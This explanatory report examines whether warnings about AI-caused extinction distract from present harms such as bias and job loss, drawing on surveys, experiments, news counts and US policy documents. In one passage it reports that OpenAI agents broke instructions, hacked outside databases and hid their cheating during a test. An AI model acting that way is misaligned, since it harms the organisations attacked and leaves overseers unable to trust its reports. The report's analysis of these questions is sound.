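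In September 2026 Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, called talk of extinction "a kind of grandiose distraction" from the many AI disasters that would leave survivors. He said it draws people into arguing about how a language model could make a pathogen that kills everyone without human staff in the laboratory. A reader who works in the field had told him that a more likely disaster was a war with AI systems, and possibly people, on both sides. The reader thought humanity might well win, but wasn't sure he'd want to be one of the survivors. Marshall still wants regulation, and compares the AI race to a Manhattan Project run by private companies, with a trillion-dollar prize for the first bomb and no safety rules.

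Two writers in Breakthrough Journal use a 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation, to make much the same point. RAND ruled out nuclear war as a way AI could cause extinction because there aren't enough usable warheads to kill everyone, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people and perhaps billions.

Most of these disasters are long-run risks, so Marshall could be right even if fear of extinction takes nothing away from victims of biased hiring tools. His complaint matters most when someone drafts a law. A model that could help someone kill ten million people would pass a safety test that covers only human extinction. His complaint is less convincing as a criticism of everyone who fears extinction, since many of them also worry about smaller catastrophes. Most of the money in Shulman and Thornley's package, for instance, would go to preventing pandemics.

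### Three claims in one complaint

Hanna and Bender write that AI labs justify their posturing with pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". This combines three claims that need different evidence:

- Concern for long-run risks causes displacement.
- Long-run risks deserve less priority because they are speculative.
- The concern serves the people who voice it.

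Only the claim about displacement is about distraction, and it can be true or false whatever one thinks of the other two. If an agency moves ten investigators from discrimination cases to study loss of control, it displaces work on a present harm even if loss of control is a real danger. But if the people studying it would otherwise have studied asteroids, their work takes nothing from victims of discrimination, even if the danger is imaginary and their time is wasted.

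The long-run risks have become less speculative since the critics first wrote. In their *Scientific American* article, Hanna and Bender said that language models can't reason at all. By 2026 the *Breakthrough Journal* writers, who are sceptical of extinction scenarios, were describing how OpenAI's agents had broken their instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating during a test. They blame OpenAI's training of the agents, impossible tasks, a badly secured test environment and safeguards that the company had switched off. The incident is far from evidence that AI could cause extinction, but AI agents that hack other organisations' computers can no longer be called "imaginary".

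The claim about companies' motives is also separate. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that AI companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). If she is right about why companies issue warnings, we still don't know whether the warnings are accurate or whether regulators neglected anything because of them.

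### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and his six co-authors tried to turn what critics had said in the press into a formal argument that one could test. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Tech executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
3. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
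4. Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.

A further premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today. The conclusion that it does distract from them follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would divert attention from present harms.

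| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since the money could help with both |
| Executives dominate and call for self-regulation | Partly: they are prominent, but so are academics and others | Probably not; they already had power and money | It could |
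| Companies frame discussion around future risks | Little evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | To some extent, if they also play down current harms |
| Politicians focus on future AI | Recent laws suggest not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

They also doubt the premise that links these effects to distraction, because attention isn't always zero-sum, and they cite an analysis by Grunewald in support. They conclude that the claims behind the argument are "largely unsupported", but accept that there may be some distraction and that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about present harms may want developers to remove biased and toxic material from training data, while on some views of existential risk that work would achieve nothing.

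Their best point is that it is risky for a company to try to avoid regulation by warning that its product could kill everyone, because the warning is likely to make voters and politicians want more regulation. Tobacco and energy companies also had plenty of influence over policy, and they typically used it to play down the dangers.

Other parts of the evidence are thin. To show that companies talk about current harms, the paper cites Google's chief executive, who called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model unacceptable and took the feature offline. But a company can respond to current harms and still warn about extinction. The paper's main example of a politician is Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The veto does show that he wasn't fixated on catastrophe, but the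 legislature had already spent time debating and passing the bill, and critics say that long-run concerns use up legislators' time.

Swoboda and colleagues also state the argument in a form that is easy to defeat. Their version requires critics to establish all four effects, though a single one could cause some displacement. They leave out DAIR's complaint that talk of digital minds shifts blame away from companies, which someone could believe while accepting all their verdicts.

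Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter that DAIR attacked. His affiliation is a reason to check the paper's evidence carefully, though his co-authors list only academic posts. One co-author, Carina Prunkl, argued in earlier work with Whittlestone against dividing AI risks into two camps. Critics also have positions to defend. Hanna, for example, works for an institute that opposes the longtermist view of AI.

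### When two worries compete

Suppose, as a made-up example, that people devote 100 units of attention to AI risk, with 5 going to long-run risks and 95 to present harms. If the share going to long-run risks then rises to 20%, present harms could get less attention or more, depending on how much the total grows.

| Total attention afterwards | Long-run risks (20%) | Present harms (80%) | Change for present harms |
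|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 80 | −15 |
| 119 | 24 | 95 | 0 |
| 150 | 30 | 120 | +25 |

If present harms' share of attention falls from 95% to 80%, total attention must grow by about 19% (0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.19) for them to get as much as before. If it grows by more, they get more attention despite their smaller share. A critic who points out that long-run risks now take up four times as large a share of the debate therefore hasn't yet shown that present harms get less attention.

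A rise in attention to present harms doesn't rule out displacement either. Suppose that without talk of extinction, total attention would have grown by 10% with the shares unchanged, giving present harms 104.5 units. With that talk, the total rises to 120 and the long-run share to 20%. Present harms then get 96 units, up from 95 but 8.5 fewer than they would have had. This is a problem for Swoboda and colleagues, who rely partly on evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of existential risk increased. To detect displacement, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without that talk.

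The worry about displacement becomes more reasonable as long-run risks take up more of the debate. If they take up 5% of attention, dropping them entirely would increase attention to present harms by at most about 5%, compared with 25% if they take up 20%.

Defenders of work on existential risk think that worries about a technology usually grow together, so a new reason to fear it doesn't normally make people less afraid of it for the old reasons. Survey experiments can test whether AI is an exception. These defenders also find the distraction complaint odd, since people seldom tell campaigners against nuclear war that they distract from smaller wars.

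This is probably right about most people's opinions, but it is less convincing where time or money is fixed. A legislature has limited hours for debate, and a foundation that has set aside $10 million for AI can't give the same dollar to two groups. Even then, the time or money may come from something other than work on present AI harms. An extra hour of debate on loss of control could replace an hour on fishing quotas, leaving the time for AI discrimination unchanged.

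Long-run concerns could also do harm even if they used up no time or money. Political opponents of a proposal often pick the least plausible argument for it and ignore the rest. If a bill's sponsors cite both discrimination and extinction, a legislator who finds talk of extinction silly may dismiss the whole bill. But someone who doesn't care about bias may support a bill because of the danger of engineered viruses.

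Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied to the *Nature* editorial that it is absurd to suppose people can't worry about two things at once. They argue that if software designed to be addictive is contributing to a mental health crisis, it will make every other threat harder to deal with, including the long-run ones. They also point out that some near-term threats, such as criminals using language models to develop weapons of mass destruction, only become apparent to people who follow the latest AI. These examples show why one team might sensibly study present and long-run risks together, though an agency may still not have enough staff to work on everything.

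### Price's reply to Nature

Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks the *Nature* editors made a basic mistake about risk. His rule is "big bang, low bar": the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be for us to ignore it safely. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they test many healthy people with mild chest pain to avoid sending home someone having a heart attack.

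Price's main example is the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, but the agency's engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the chance was more like 1 in 100.

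Price suggests a stricter standard for AI, taken from commercial flying. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in 10 million per flight. He treats this as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that could wipe out humanity. The median answer of 10% in the AI Impacts survey is a million times this limit. Comparing one flight with the entire future of AI is odd, but the gap is so wide that precision hardly matters. Even if the true risk were a thousand times lower than the survey's figure, it would still be a thousand times the limit.

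Price accepts that the probabilities are rough and that experts dispute them, but says this is common in risk management and that doing nothing is also a choice. He also accepts that the rule could forbid almost anything if it applied to tiny chances of enormous disasters, but says the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny.

This is a good answer to people who would set long-run risks aside because they are speculative. Serious scientists disagree about the danger, and the *Nature* editors had no comparable body of expertise to justify calling one side's concerns fearmongering. The rule also supports Marshall, since a war that kills hundreds of millions deserves attention even when it is unlikely. The rule gives less support to any particular law. An emergency room can accept false alarms because a heart test is cheap, and research on AI risk is also fairly cheap, but a long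 pause could delay new medicines.

Price's rule doesn't answer the claim about displacement. Even if he is right and long-run risks deserve 20 of the 100 units of attention in the example, attention to present harms still falls from 95 units to 80 unless the total grows. Price acknowledges that time and money are finite, and he recommends a joined-up approach to both kinds of risk so that people don't specialise inefficiently. That might make the 80 units go further. He could also argue that the trade was worth making, but some people would still be right that they had lost out.

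## Public concern and news coverage

Researchers can test whether attention to AI has a fixed total, and psychologists were studying a similar question long before the dispute over AI began. Elke Weber and others proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that growing more worried about one danger makes them less worried about others. Early support came from farmers in Argentina, who became less worried about politics as they became more worried about the climate.

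The Covid-19 pandemic was a much bigger test. If the pool is finite, fear of the virus should have reduced worry about climate change, but it mostly didn't. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British people before the pandemic and during its first months, and found little sign that they had become less concerned about the climate. Matthew Sisco and colleagues, a group that included Weber, also found no finite pool of worry. They did find something like a finite pool of attention: as people talked more about the virus, they talked less about the climate.

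People could keep worrying about biased software even if newspapers stopped covering it, so evidence that they still worry doesn't show that the coverage has continued.

### Three experiments with AI headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make people worry less about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 and registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to pass off a chance finding as a prediction. The first experiment, in February, had 3,000 American participants, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

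Each participant was in one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The headlines were based on real ones, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in how sensational they were.

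Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three questions.

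The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed the ratings. An adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many, a few will look like real effects by chance. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

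| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
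| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines worked as intended, since people who read them thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If people had only a limited amount of worry, the seven figures for immediate risks should be negative. Six are positive, though only the one from Study 1 is clearly more than noise. Reading about extinction may make people slightly more worried about AI in general, which defenders of work on existential risk would expect.

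The exception is in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought that things like bias and job loss would matter somewhat less if they happened, a fall of 0.42. This result narrowly misses the usual cutoff for statistical significance after the correction but would have passed easily without it, so it deserves to be taken seriously.

Study 3 used the same question and found a small rise. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, a range that excludes a fall of 0.42. However, half the people in Study 2 were British, and each rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate risks, while those in Study 3 were all American and rated every statement. The fall could be real among British readers, who were not tested again.

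It's also hard to know what a change of 0.42 on the impact scale means. Participants in Study 3 rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks, although existential risks include the possible end of humanity. They may have been imagining something milder than extinction, or they may have used the top of the scale for anything that sounded serious.

On the other two questions, participants rated immediate risks well above existential ones, even after reading five headlines about catastrophe.

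### What five headlines can and can't show

The experiment shows that most people still care about present harms a few minutes after reading a handful of stories about extinction. Critics had often assumed the opposite without testing it.

But the comparison is between people who read about extinction and people who read nothing, so the effects in the table don't include what happens when stories about extinction replace other news. If an editor runs a story on superintelligence instead of one on wrongful arrests, readers miss what the story on arrests would have taught them. This may be the most likely way for news about extinction to reduce concern about present harms.

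Ratings also don't require people to choose between risks. Someone can give bias and extinction nine out of ten each, but a legislator with limited time has to put one first. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank the risks. They also asked whether participants would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in Study 2, how much they supported AI policies. These outcomes are more relevant to the dispute than the ratings are. But the article concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact, so its headline finding is about worry rather than priorities or political support.

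By February 2024, newspapers had been reporting warnings of extinction for most of a year, so the experiment measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably seen many already, including those in the control group. If the first wave of warnings in 2023 had changed how people thought about present harms, it would have affected all four groups equally, and comparing them would not have revealed the change.

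In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-run risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. This is better supported than the article's title, which says without qualification that existential narratives don't distract. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

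Longer exposure to the subject can change people's estimates of the danger considerably. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people before and after a roughly hour-long Harvard book event at which Nate Soares argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Nine of the 15 who knew little about the topic raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

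The survey respondents had chosen to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There was no comparison group, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The survey didn't ask about bias, fraud or jobs, so we can't tell whether the newly alarmed attendees cared any less about them. Those questions could easily be added to a survey at the next such event.

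### Which messages move people

Campaigners want to know which of the two kinds of risk will get people to write to their representatives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

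Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. A typical participant therefore saw each message a little over three times, alongside varying sets of other messages. This method required people to choose between messages, which the ratings in the headline experiments did not.

Jobs ranked first among the themes, and children also did very well. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups. Participants aged 18 to 24 ranked it slightly higher, at fourth of six. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle and appealed most to the oldest participants and to Trump voters.

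Each theme had only three messages, so one message could noticeably change a theme's result. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower its theme's average. Without it, people picked the mental health messages as best about as often as worst. The existential theme might also have done better with different wording. Finding a message compelling in a survey also doesn't mean that a person will act on it.

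The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the consultancy Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to demand stricter rules on AI. They share the fear of extinction and say it moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. But they also argue in the paper for a campaign built around jobs and children, a strategy the result supports.

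Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letter, the one-sentence statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Reports of a present harm seem to have raised public interest in regulation more than two years of warnings about extinction did. If these findings are right, the critics' fear that extinction will monopolise public attention looks exaggerated.

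They suggest three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. These are plausible, but the message test doesn't distinguish them from the simpler explanation that many people don't believe the warnings.

If campaigners who fear extinction followed this advice, they would spend their budgets talking about unemployment and children's safety. Contrary to the distraction claim, concern about long-term risks would then increase attention to present ones. Whether this helped people who had lost their jobs would depend on which policies the campaigners asked for. A limit on training very large models, for example, would do little for a translator whose clients have already switched to a chatbot.

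Worry about jobs may also be harder to turn into political pressure than the scores suggest. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. An earlier Seismic survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. If public attention is limited, those subjects may draw more of it away from AI than the risk of extinction draws away from AI's present harms.

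### How much of the news is about extinction

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) counted the harms that news articles attributed to AI between January 2022 and October 2024. They began with about 1.2 million English-language articles that mentioned terms such as "chatbot" or "facial recognition". They kept those from national news outlets with a political bias rating and tried to download the text. Paywalls and dead links blocked most attempts, which left 42,853 articles from 27 countries.

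GPT-4o identified the articles that described an effect of AI and summarised each negative effect in a sentence, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the authors sorted 1,060 of these by hand and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4o then sorted the whole set.

| Category | Examples | Negative impacts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job loss, deception, election misinformation | 14,824 | 31.1% |
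| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 9,169 | 19.2% |
| System and operational | Security flaws, unsafe automation | 6,766 | 14.2% |
| Cognitive | Mental health, over-reliance | 3,345 | 7.0% |
| AI governance | Harmful effects of policies on AI | 2,926 | 6.1% |
| Information | False or low-quality output | 2,464 | 5.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, hate speech | 2,353 | 4.9% |
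| Usability | Products that are hard to adopt or use | 1,720 | 3.6% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 1,647 | 3.5% |
| Ethical | Unequal access to AI | 1,107 | 2.3% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 560 | 1.2% |
| Structure and power | Concentration of power in a few firms | 466 | 1.0% |

Existential risk made up 1,647 of the impacts, or 3.45%. The share is larger by article, because an article that mentions existential risk usually mentions other harms too. About 7.2% of the 16,312 articles mentioned an existential risk, compared with 50.6% for societal risks and 32.9% for legal and rights-related ones. Those roughly 1,180 articles were less than 3% of all the AI articles the researchers managed to download.

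GPT-4o's labels for existential risk seem fairly reliable. On the hand-sorted sample, it found 95% of the true cases, and 75% of the cases it labelled existential were correct. If we adjust for both kinds of error, the true share is a little under 3%. The humans put 38 of their 1,060 impacts in this category, or 3.6%. The instructions, as printed in the paper, define existential threats as "potential inequalities in accessing AI technologies", which is the wording meant for the ethical category, but GPT-4o appears to have used the category's name instead of the definition. Its labels for some other categories are much less reliable. It found only 27% of the impacts about structure and power, so the 1.0% in the last row could easily be too low.

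Existential risks appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-biased outlets and 6.8% of those from left-biased ones, and in 9.0% of European articles compared with 6.7% of North American ones. In every region, societal risks were the most common category, followed by legal and rights-related risks.

These numbers show that extinction did not dominate coverage of AI, at least in these outlets, and they limit how much other coverage it could have displaced over the whole period. Even if every mention of an existential risk had replaced a mention of something else, removing them all would have raised the number of other mentions by less than 4%.

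An average over 34 months can hide short spikes in coverage, though. Most of the famous warnings came within a few weeks in the spring of 2023, when laws were being drafted and summits planned, but Allaham and colleagues don't break the count down by month. They also count every article equally, so a front-page story about human extinction gets the same weight as a short item about a chatbot on page 20. Their sample omits most paywalled newspapers, which legislators and their staff may be more likely to read, and all coverage from Latin America or in languages other than English.

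The categories also don't match the division between present harms and long-run risks. An article that predicts mass unemployment counts as societal even if the unemployment is decades away. A chatbot that gives instructions for a biological weapon counts under content safety. The share of coverage about long-run risks is therefore larger than 3.45%, possibly much larger, and only the part about extinction and loss of control is small.

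### What happened to attention after the warnings of 2023

Interest in existential risk rose sharply over about ten weeks in the spring of 2023. If the total amount of attention were fixed, interest in present harms should have dropped at the same time. Five kinds of evidence are relevant to whether it did.

Google searches provide the most detailed data. Between the months after ChatGPT's launch and the months after the warnings, searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1.0 standard deviation, a unit based on how much a topic's searches normally vary. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by 0.5 and those for copyright by 1.3, while searches for autonomous weapons fell by 0.5. Searches for most of the critics and their organisations held steady or rose.

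But interest in everything to do with AI was growing that year. A simple statistical model is meant to account for this by holding interest in AI constant and testing whether searches for a topic fell when searches for existential risk rose. For ten of the 14 topics, critics and organisations it covers, the estimated effect can't be distinguished from zero. The other four are below.

| Search term | Change for each standard deviation of interest in existential risk | 95% interval |
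|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 |

The two search terms that fell are subjects, and the two that rose are a critic and a campaigning organisation. We would expect this if the quarrel over extinction brought publicity to the people involved but little to the harms they wanted to discuss. Four results out of 14 are too few to establish that pattern, and copyright covers much more than AI. The model also assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which can't be quite right. Still, the results are less reassuring than the rising totals alone.

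The second kind of evidence, follower counts on Twitter (renamed X that summer), has the same problem. Critics such as Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan gained followers faster during and after the wave of warnings, with sudden jumps for all three. People may have followed Bender to read about discrimination, or to watch her argue with people who fear superintelligence.

The third and fourth kinds are policy and money. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job loss as well as catastrophic risks, and foundations kept funding organisations that work on present harms. At the Bletchley summit, however, three of the four roundtables about risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The British organisers had said beforehand that other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation,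 which is a reasonable division of labour if those other bodies do the work.

The last kind is a comparison with environmentalism. Few people complain that climate change distracts from overfishing, and defenders of work on existential risk sometimes offer this as evidence that a large future danger needn't crowd out smaller present ones. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because environmentalists mostly agree that climate change is real and serious, so few of them would make the complaint even if it were right. Someone could argue that air pollution deserved more of the attention, since it contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, many of them from the same fuels that warm the planet. Rich countries had also mostly brought their air pollution under better control before they took up climate change, whereas critics fear that with AI the future danger will be taken up before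 the present harms are under control.

All this evidence shares a limitation, which is that standard deviations don't show the absolute level of interest. Interest in existential risk rose a great deal compared with its usual level, but that level was tiny. If searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low throughout, as Trippenbach and colleagues found, there was never much interest that could have displaced attention to other issues.

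One could also doubt that any of this is worth measuring, and argue that people should debate the risks themselves. If everyone agreed on how likely extinction was and how bad present harms were, they might also agree on how much attention each deserved, and the charge of distraction would disappear. Almost anyone would accept less attention to other problems if the chance of extinction were 10% within a few decades, and a negligible risk would deserve no attention even if it displaced nothing.

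This is right about what drives the dispute, but the evidence is still useful. People won't agree on the probability of extinction any time soon, and lawmakers have to divide their attention anyway. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% could both support a safety agency more easily if they knew it wouldn't weaken enforcement of discrimination law.

### The autumn of 2026

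The warnings were much more prominent in September 2026. After the summer's news about the hacking by OpenAI's agents, a researcher publicly left Anthropic over the danger to humanity, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If talk of extinction can displace concern about present harms, that concern should have fallen during this period.

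A large share of the public was alarmed. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September about the risk that AI will destroy humanity. According to *Poll* (2026), an article from the conservative outlet Blaze Media, 17% thought this outcome almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounds the 63% total up to about two-thirds. By the end of the month, 73% of people in another poll were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

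These figures may overstate how worried people are. It is easy to tell a pollster that you are concerned, and people who really thought human extinction almost certain would presumably do more about it than most of that 17% have done. In the same Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue unabated.

Even in that month, people worried more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Quinnipiac University found the same, and one of its computer scientists said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm.

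This is some evidence against displacement, though misuse by people includes both present and long-run risks. A respondent worried about misuse might be thinking of voice-cloning fraud or of a terrorist attack with an engineered virus. Concern about jobs is a clearer case. CBS News found wide concern that AI will take jobs, as in its earlier polls, and the people who expected job losses were also more pessimistic about AI in other ways. We would expect this if worries about AI grow together, but it could also mean that some people are more pessimistic than others about everything.

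The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. If the August poll was about as large as September's, the three-point difference could easily be chance. The number moved surprisingly little considering how much alarming news there had been in between.

Longer trends differ by political group. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. The later figures are 61% and 44%. An average across the whole public would hide this split. If people have a finite pool of worry, and fear of extinction displaces other concerns, liberals should have become less concerned about discrimination or surveillance over the same years, while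 conservatives should have changed little.

To settle the matter, a pollster would have to ask the same people about several AI harms before and after a wave of warnings, as Evensen and colleagues did with climate change and Covid-19. Most of the September polls surveyed different samples, once each. They show that concern about jobs and misuse was high when fear of extinction was also high, but not how high that concern would have been in a month with fewer warnings.

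Voters' worry may also be the wrong measure of distraction. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, wrote that month that talk of new legal regimes shouldn't "distract from the fact that there's no AI exemption" from existing laws. Her concern was about what officials and commentators spend their time on, which polls of voters don't measure. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, quotes her in support of relying mainly on existing laws, but Khan also said that governments could and should pursue new efforts alongside enforcement.

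A count of news stories would give better evidence. The sample that Allaham and colleagues used ends almost two years before the warnings of September 2026, when the share of articles about extinction was probably far above 7%. Repeating their method for each month of that autumn could show whether the number of stories about discrimination, fraud and deepfakes fell, or whether newspapers just published more about AI overall.

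## What lawmakers have acted on

If long-term framings of AI risk divert attention from present harms, the effect should be easier to find in law than in opinion polls, because legislators' time is limited. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) counted which risks came up in 684 American federal documents on AI.

### A count of 684 documents

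The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University. They include enacted laws, bills that never became law, executive orders and agency papers, and their last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, scored each document on 24 kinds of risk. Coverage counted as minimal if a document had a few sentences about a risk but no specific measures, and as good if it had clear measures against the risk, usually in at least a paragraph.

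| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 16.4% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
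| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 |
| Inequality and job quality | 36 | 5.3% | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3.1% | 1 |

The category closest to loss of control is AI pursuing its own goals. More than twice as many documents mention discrimination as mention this category, and nearly four times as many cover discrimination in detail. Dangerous capabilities appear in 123 documents and discrimination in 87, but the dangerous capabilities category includes persuasion and hacking, which people already use AI for, and about as many documents cover one in detail as the other.

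The documents cover inequality, environmental harm and concentration of power in very little detail. Hung and colleagues suggest that coverage is thin when a harm is indirect or cumulative, or when nobody is clearly responsible for it. Privacy and computer security already have agencies and bodies of law, so drafters have something to copy. This explanation doesn't depend on when the harm occurs, and it would also explain why so few documents deal with AI that pursues its own goals.

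The paper's appendix appears to swap two descriptions, defining the fraud category as the use of AI to build weapons and the weapons category as the use of AI for scams. If this is only a printing error, the counts are right, but if the language model worked from the swapped descriptions, the figures of 160 and 112 should be switched. This is worth checking because only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, which is oddly low. However, the category also covers plagiarism and sexual deepfakes, which have little to do with finance.

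### Why the count can't show displacement

The table gives one total for six years, so it doesn't show whether lawmakers' work on discrimination slowed after the warnings of spring 2023. The 87 documents on discrimination could have appeared at a steady 14 or 15 a year, or 70 could have come before the warnings and 17 afterwards, and only the second pattern would suggest displacement.

A researcher could split the count by date, but the change of president would complicate the comparison. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had dealt with discrimination at length. A fall in documents about discrimination after that date would probably result more from the election than from fear of extinction.

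The total also mixes proposals with law, so a bill that died in committee counts as much as an executive order that every agency had to follow. A count of bills is useful for studying what legislators paid attention to, but it is a poor measure of whom the law protects.

AGORA also leaves out most laws that apply to AI but don't mention it. An employer who rejects women because of a biased hiring tool can violate the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which is not in the archive. The count therefore understates protection against present harms much more than protection against loss of control, because present harms often resemble wrongs that older laws cover, while few older laws deal with anything like loss of control.

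The scoring adds some uncertainty. The project that produced the scores chose Claude after comparing several models with human experts on only six documents. Hung and colleagues call for more extensive validation. GPT-4o missed most mentions of concentrated power in the news study by Allaham and colleagues, so the 21 documents here may also be an undercount.

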